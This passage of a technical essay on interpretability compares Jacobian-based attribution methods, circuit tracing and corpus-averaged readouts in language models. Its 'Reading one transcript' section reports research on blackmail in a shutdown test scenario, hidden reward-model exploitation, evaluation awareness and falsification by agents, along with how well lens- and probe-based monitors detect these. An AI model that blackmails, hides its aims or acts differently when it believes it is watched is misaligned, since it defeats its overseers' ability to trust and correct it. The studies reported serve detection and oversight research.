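| Raise to 2 | +2.000 | −0.363 | +0.477 |

The fixed gate gets the direction of a small change wrong but gives the exact effect of setting $z$ to zero. So Golden's map describes how the output is built up from zero, given the gates, and is not a better derivative.

Normalization shows why the ordinary Jacobian can't reconstruct the output. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). If we hold the divisor fixed at 5, the map multiplies by 0.2 and gives the same output. The ordinary Jacobian times (3, 4) gives (0, 0), because making the vector longer doesn't change the normalized result.

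For attention, the full derivative has the two parts that Jaca and colleagues distinguished, one from changed content and one from changed weights. *Sessa* (2026) writes it out for an output that sums value vectors $v_j$ with weights $\alpha_j$, and an earlier token's vector $x_\tau$:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_\tau} = \alpha_\tau\frac{\partial v_\tau}{\partial x_\tau} + \sum_j v_j\,\frac{\partial \alpha_j}{\partial x_\tau}.$$

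The detached Jacobian keeps the first term and drops the sum, which is the effect of the token on where the model attends.

### What the matrices contain

Golden breaks each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ranked by strength. One pair is usually much stronger than the rest. The *stable rank*, which is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, equals 1 when only one pair has nonzero strength. Averaged over 100 short phrases, the stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

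The directions often correspond to sensible words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions in Llama 3.2 3B decode to possible next words such as "most" and "first". The input directions decode to words in the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin", along with others with no clear connection to it. In Qwen 3 14B, the early layers are unintelligible, but words like "bridge" and "highway" become readable by layer 25, and the model's prediction, "only", becomes prominent later.

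Golden also used the matrices to steer models. In one example, Golden took the matrix from a middle layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a different prompt, "Here is a painting of the", and mixed the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued the prompt with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. This was a pilot test with only one example for each of three models. A matrix with one dominant direction produces nearly the same output direction whatever it multiplies, so the method may work much like adding an ordinary steering vector.

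### Crossing a switching point

In the small network, the second neuron is on only when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$. Suppose we compute the matrix (5, −1) at (3, 1) and then raise $x_2$.

| Input | True output | Output from the fixed matrix |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 14 | 14 |
| (3, 2) | 13 | 13 |
| (3, 3) | 12 | 12 |
| (3, 4) | 14 | 11 |
| (3, 5) | 16 | 10 |

Beyond (3, 3), the second neuron is off and the correct row is (2, 2). Raising $x_2$ then increases the output, while the old matrix predicts that the output will keep falling. The matrix doesn't show where the neuron switches off. Removing an input can also turn the neuron off. The score of $x_1$ at (3, 1) is 15, but setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by only 12 because the second neuron turns off.

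Golden says that the detached Jacobian would be extremely different a short distance from the input, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings of real tokens. That is true of ordinary use, but someone who asks what a word contributed usually wants to know what the model would have done with a different word, and swapping words changes the input a lot.

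Holding the gates fixed can still predict some finite changes well. *RelP* holds the same three things constant. On the task with two names, its estimates for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large correlated at 0.956 with the effects measured by actual patching, compared with 0.006 for the ordinary gradient.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used the RelP rules to find the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a singular or plural verb. They then tested these neurons in the original model, with nothing held constant, by replacing every other neuron's activation with its average. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the behaviour, and replacing only those neurons removed nearly all of it. One backward pass with fixed gates did better than integrated gradients with ten passes in almost every setting, though ten points may be too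 few for an accurate integral. These tests are much stronger evidence for fixed gates than exact reconstruction is.

### Circuit tracing

The best-known use of fixed nonlinearities is Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). The method draws a graph of how internal *features*, such as one for the word "digital", led to a model's output on one prompt.

The researchers first train a substitute for the MLPs, made of millions of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. In an 18-layer model, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, so for each prompt they study, the researchers add back the substitute's errors as constants to make every activation match the original model. They also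 fix the attention weights and the normalization divisors.

The direct effect of one feature on another is then linear. If an active feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and writes the direction $d_s$, and a later feature $t$ reads along $e_t$, the connection between them is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; e_t^T J\, d_s,$$

summed over the layers that $s$ writes to. Here $J$ is the Jacobian with the attention weights, divisors and MLP outputs held constant. The connections into a feature add up exactly to its total input. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold for becoming active.

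For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. Reversing the features for 9 gave 91, although 92 would be expected if the model had added 6 to 6.

In a broader test, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the original model and in the linearized version. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The effects differed most in size, which the researchers suspect is due to the fixed normalization.

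Fixing attention sometimes removes the part of the computation we want to explain. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. The researchers call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases. They also kept the attention weights fixed when they intervened on features, so these interventions could not detect effects through attention.

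An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so the credit for it belongs to pairs of features. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations in terms of these pairs to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) looks for the signals that cause an attention head to attend from one token to another.

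### From one prompt to all prompts

Part of the connection between two features runs directly through the residual stream and is the same in every prompt. Its strength $V_{ij}$ depends only on what feature $i$ writes and what feature $j$ reads. Computing these weights requires no derivatives or averages, but many of them are misleading. Because millions of features share the stream, two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together.

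To filter out these connections, Ameisen and colleagues bring averaging back. They multiply each weight by the average strength of $i$, counting each case in proportion to the strength of $j$:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{avg}} = \frac{E[a_i a_j]}{E[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

A weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if $i$ has strength 4 whenever $j$ is active. The connections that ranked highest after this correction were easier to interpret.

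But the average hides suppression. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so their connection also becomes 0. Some very small weights rank high mainly because their features often occur together. The average also leaves out effects carried by attention, because these depend on where the model attends in each prompt.

Looking at a narrower set of inputs worked better. When the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most connections made sense without averaging.

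### Using the true derivative at one prompt

*Jacobian Scopes* holds nothing constant and averages nothing. Liu and colleagues take the ordinary Jacobian $J_t$ from the embedding of token $t$ to the model's final vector and score the token by

$$\text{influence}_t = \lVert v^T J_t\rVert.$$

This is the largest first-order change along a direction $v$ that a nudge of a given size to the token can cause. One backward pass gives the scores for every token. The choice of $v$ determines what the scores measure. *Semantic Scope* uses the unembedding vector of one possible next word. *Temperature Scope* uses the direction of the final vector, to capture effects on the model's confidence. *Fisher Scope* uses the direction in which a small change most alters the whole set of next-word probabilities.

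The table shows results for four of the models in the removal test on story passages. Each number combines the drops in the correct word's log-probability, so higher is better.

| Method | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.10 | 0.67 | 1.71 | 1.39 |
| Gradient times input | 1.28 | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.39 |
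| Semantic Scope | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.17 | 1.86 | 1.55 |

All the scopes did far better than random choice, so a derivative at a single point can identify tokens whose complete removal matters. Liu and colleagues say their scopes consistently outperform integrated gradients, but Semantic Scope did slightly worse than integrated gradients in both Qwen models, on these passages and on translation.

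Semantic Scope is the only one of the three that targets the correct word, yet it did no better than the others on any of the four models. One likely reason is that it measures effects on that word's logit, while the test measures the word's log-probability, which also depends on the logits of all the other words.

The test checks only whether the scores find important tokens. A score is the length of a vector, so it has no sign. When Llama-3.2 1B describes someone as "liberal", Semantic Scope gives a high score to the earlier word "Columbia". This means the "liberal" logit is sensitive to that word's embedding, but it doesn't mean that removing the word would make "liberal" less likely.

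## What averages can say about an individual decision

Suppose a feature inside a language model raises an output by 1 per unit in 80% of contexts and lowers it by 1 per unit in the other 20%. Its average slope is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This average correctly summarizes the contexts as a whole, but it has the wrong sign for 20% of them, and no context has a slope of 0.6.

Averaging over more text makes the average more precise, but the average can still be a poor guide to one case. With 1,000 contexts, the sampling error of the average is only about 0.025, while the slopes themselves still have a standard deviation of 0.8.

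The average alone also doesn't show how common the exceptions are. It would be 0.6 if the slope were 0.6 everywhere, or if it were 10 in 6% of contexts and 0 in the rest. Knowing the standard deviation narrows this down. If the slopes have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, Cantelli's inequality says that the share of contexts where the slope is zero or has the opposite sign is at most

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+m^2}.$$

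In the example, this limit is 64%, well above the true share of 20%. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the limit is 20%.

### From a population to one case

A path average compares an individual case with one chosen alternative. Suppose a bank's model scores a loan applicant, and we run integrated gradients from a typical applicant to this one. The resulting attributions add up to the difference between the two applicants' scores. We can't read from them how the applicant's score would change if their income rose by a tenth, because that is a different comparison.

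The average derivative over nearby inputs is also relevant to an individual decision, but it describes a smoothed version of the model, and smoothing can remove a sharp step that determined the decision.

A corpus average applied to this activation combines an individual state with a general map. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the Jacobian lens to compare how well models recognise danger, therefore treats the readout as what the model could put into words rather than as a prediction of its next token. The earlier prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Eiffel Tower opened in" have the same activation at "Tower", so the lens gives the same words for both. If "Paris" is among them, the city is available to the model in both prompts, but this doesn't explain why a city followed one prompt and a year followed the other.

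Cui, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DV-Lens*, separate the quantities involved. Their method reads the columns of a model's weight matrices through Jacobians averaged over prompts. Let $w$ be the direction that one column writes, and let $a(x)$ be how strongly the model uses it on prompt $x$. Then

$$r(x) = W_U J(x)\,w, \qquad c(x) = a(x)\,r(x), \qquad \bar r = W_U\,E[J(x)]\,w.$$

For this prompt, the first is the effect per unit and the second is the first-order contribution. The third is the averaged readout, which the paper states is "not the activation-weighted contribution realized on any individual prompt".

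The difference can be large. In this version of the opening example, the feature is six times as strong in the minority contexts.

| Contexts | Share | Strength | Slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 80% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minority | 20% | 6 | −1 | −6 |
| Average | | 2 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

In a minority context, multiplying the average slope by the feature's strength gives 3.6, but the feature contributes −6. Even averaged across contexts, the feature's contribution has the opposite sign from the average slope, because the feature is strongest where its effect is reversed.

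Real readouts may behave much better than this. In finite-difference tests on nine models, Cui and colleagues found that their readouts predicted the sign of small changes in the logits 98% of the time. But these tests changed activations only slightly, so they measured the slope and not the contribution of the whole activation.

### Circuits that change with the prompt

Researchers who look for circuits usually combine each component's effects over many prompts before deciding which components to keep. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much these effects vary. In GPT-2 small, they computed the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt, without using derivatives. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. When it is exactly half, Cantelli's inequality implies that the edge has no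 effect or the opposite effect on at most a fifth of prompts.

For estimates from edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the inequality allows a zero or reversed estimate on half the prompts or more. Some of that variation is approximation error, but the exact effects also vary, because the true effect of a patch depends on the prompt and the replacement.

Méloux and colleagues then looked for circuits in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters each. They measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of edges in both by the number in at least one. When they drew a new random sample from the same prompts, the average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. The overlap was 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts and 0.790 when they generated new prompts of the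 same kind.

Oddly, resampling changed the circuits more than rewording did. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the prompts and repeats others, so a few unusual prompts may change which borderline edges are included in the circuit.

Changing the method's settings could have a much larger effect. On a task about which year comes later, summing effects over prompts and swapping in average activations gave a circuit of 28 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Taking the median effect and swapping in activations from another prompt gave a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges but were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19% and 20% of prompts. An edge's absence from a published circuit is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use that edge on a particular prompt.

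Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a circuit is under resampling, and tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8. They also recommend varying the replacement. When they disturbed the token embeddings with random noise, the circuit they found depended on how strong the noise was.

### Reading one transcript

Running the Jacobian lens takes little compute, so *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests using it to flag transcripts for review. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The lens readout included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens vectors for words like these, the share of runs in which the model described the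 scenario as a test in its reasoning fell from 71% to 3%, and the number in which it attempted blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

This is good evidence that recognising the test lowered the rate of blackmail. It is weaker evidence that recognition caused any particular refusal, because the model still refused in 167 of the 180 edited runs. Part of the effect may also come from the written reasoning, since removing the vectors makes the model less likely to write that the scenario is a test, and what it writes influences what it does next.

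As with the Spanish passage, a word may appear in the readout without affecting the answer. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to hide this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readouts across all kinds of prompts, including neutral ones such as multiplication questions, but never in the readouts of a comparison model. The words distinguished the trained model from the comparison model, but the hidden aim presumably had nothing to do with how the trained model multiplied.

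To measure how well a detector works on single transcripts, we need to know in which ones the model recognised a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to provide this label. It adds § to its answer when it takes a prompt for an evaluation, while mostly avoiding the subject in its reasoning. When told in the system prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation, the model added the symbol to fewer than 1% of its answers.

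They then tried to predict the symbol from activations just before the model starts its reasoning. The table gives the AUC for these predictions, which is the probability that a detector ranks a random transcript with the symbol above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A probe is a simple classifier or direction fitted to activations from contrasting examples, and an activation oracle is a copy of the model trained to answer questions about an activation.

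| Prompts | Jacobian lens, best word list | Jacobian lens, Anthropic's word list | Best probe | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (user conversations) | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

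The Jacobian lens had the highest median, but that result is for the best of 22 readouts, which Donnelly and colleagues compared using the same labels. A readout chosen in advance would probably score lower, as Anthropic's word list did. On BBH, the first word of the prompt alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, better than any method in the table. A detector needs to predict better than obvious clues in the text do before we can conclude that it has found something inside the model.

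The model adds the symbol mainly to exam-like questions and seldom to the harmful requests in safety tests, so the results may not carry over to scenarios like the one about blackmail.

A detector with an excellent AUC can still perform poorly when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsification by AI agents with an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 1% of neutral turns, the probe caught only 18.9% of the falsified transcripts. At 2%, it caught 56.8%. Suppose a detector catches 19% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one transcript in a thousand is deceptive. Among 100,000 transcripts, it would flag 19 deceptive ones and 999 honest ones.

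The advantage over simpler lenses can also be small. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looks for prompts where the true answer is readable inside the model Minerva-7B although the model doesn't give it. The Jacobian lens found 25 such prompts. The logit lens found 21 of them and no others, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.125). The difference also depends on counting only the top ten, because in the remaining four prompts the true answer ranked 8th or 9th with the Jacobian lens and 17th to 21st with the logit lens.

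Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used the lens to look for disbelief. They trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to treat any statement inside a special tag as true, and counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the readouts during an answer. The original model's count was much higher with a false statement in the tag than with no statement. The trained model's count was about the same for false statements as for true ones. They took the original model's readouts on answers that the trained model had written, so different wording can't explain the gap between the models.

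These counts are averages over tokens and statements, so they support a claim about the training but don't give an error rate for a single answer. A low count could also mean that training moved the disbelief somewhere the lens can't read, since Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens to the original model. This is less likely because, in a control, models trained on a single false fact still showed disbelief of other false facts.

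Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, use averaged Jacobians to judge whether one answer is likely to be wrong. They turn words for doubt and certainty into directions in the residual stream and measure how far the activation at the end of the model's reasoning points towards doubt. They then multiply this measurement by the average entropy of the model's predictions, an ordinary measure of uncertainty. The resulting score beat established methods across three models and four benchmarks, even when they controlled for length, since wrong answers tend to be longer. Because the score includes entropy, the Jacobians are responsible for only part of this result.

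### When scores are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, under three premises, some popular methods can do no better than guessing at how the output would change in a single case if one feature moved a little.

The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients meets both conditions. So does SHAP, a close relative of the Shapley–Shubik method. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

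The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes we are asking about. This is usually true of an all-black image or a whole dataset.

Finally, the model must come from a rich class of functions. For any behaviour near the input that we want to distinguish, the class must include functions that behave that way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can represent such functions when the behaviour near the input is also piecewise linear.

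A one-feature example shows how these premises lead to the result. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. One model is $f(x) = x$. Another rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls with a slope of −1, so it also equals 1 at $x = 1$. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. Raising the feature slightly from 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's, but you can't tell from the score alone which model you have.

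"No better than guessing" is a claim about worst-case success rates. Suppose we use the score to decide whether a model's output is rising or falling. By the theorem, our lowest success rate over all the rising models in the class and our lowest over all the falling ones add up to at most 1. Guessing also gives a total of 1, whether we toss a coin (0.5 and 0.5) or always answer "rising" (1 and 0).

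These are worst-case rates, so the theorem doesn't imply that the scores are wrong half the time for networks people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also give an average-case result for the curves $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $a$ drawn from a standard bell curve. They state that the score has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

That figure depends on the baseline. For $n = 2$ and a baseline that is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the signs differ 31% of the time. A fixed baseline of 0.8 also meets the stated condition, but the signs differ only 2% of the time. The result holds for baselines that average zero.

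The experiments used five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They tested whether each method could predict if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, and integrated gradients used only 20 steps, so the results may be weak evidence about maps of larger regions or converged scores.

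The theorem does not apply to some models and tasks. In a linear model, the scores determine the slopes. For a small enough change, the gradient gives the effect by definition. In the example with two models, the score of 1 correctly measures how much the output changes between 0 and 1. The problem is using scores from a distant comparison to predict the effect of a small change.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for single features can fail when the features are correlated, even for very simple functions, but that scores for groups of features can succeed. For the product $x_1x_2$, scoring the pair as a whole avoids dividing the score arbitrarily between $x_1$ and $x_2$.

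The most reliable alternative is to run the model on changed inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for functions whose slope has a known limit. Suppose the slope never exceeds 1, and we want to detect a change in output of at least 0.01 as one feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five random trials detect such a change with 92% probability. For ten features together, they estimate that about 20,000 runs give a probability above 90%.

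A similar argument applies to corpus averages, which the theorem doesn't cover. One context contributes almost nothing to an average over thousands, so a flexible enough model could reverse a feature's effect in that context and keep almost the same average Jacobian.

### Explaining one decision

An explanation of one decision needs a stated comparison. "Why did the model answer Paris?" has no definite answer until we say which other prompt we are comparing with, for example one that names the Colosseum instead of the Eiffel Tower. With a different replacement, different components may account for the change in the answer.

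The estimate should then suit that comparison. To estimate the effect of swapping one activation, we can average the gradient along the path between its two values. A single gradient works for a very small change, or for a first search through many components, where Zhang and Wang's reliability score can identify the estimates to correct. A linear map that is exact for this input reproduces the logit for "Paris" but doesn't predict the swap's effect. A corpus average can suggest which concepts to test.

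It helps to report, with any mean derivative, the standard deviation across contexts, the share of contexts where the derivative has the opposite sign to the mean, and the derivative at the prompt in question. For one output, computing the derivative at the prompt takes a single backward pass. In a minority context of the opening example, it would be −1 against a mean of 0.6, which would show that the prompt is an exception. Reporting only the −1 would wrongly suggest that the feature usually lowers the output.

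We can check all of this with a real intervention, in which we replace the activation, run the rest of the model and measure the change. If the model samples its answers at random, we need many runs with and without the replacement, as in the blackmail test, because two runs can differ by chance. We can also make an edit of the same size in an unrelated direction to see whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

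When the estimate differs from the effect we measure by replacing a component, the measured effect is the correct one for that replacement. But a small measured effect doesn't prove that the model didn't use the component, because another component may compensate for the replacement.
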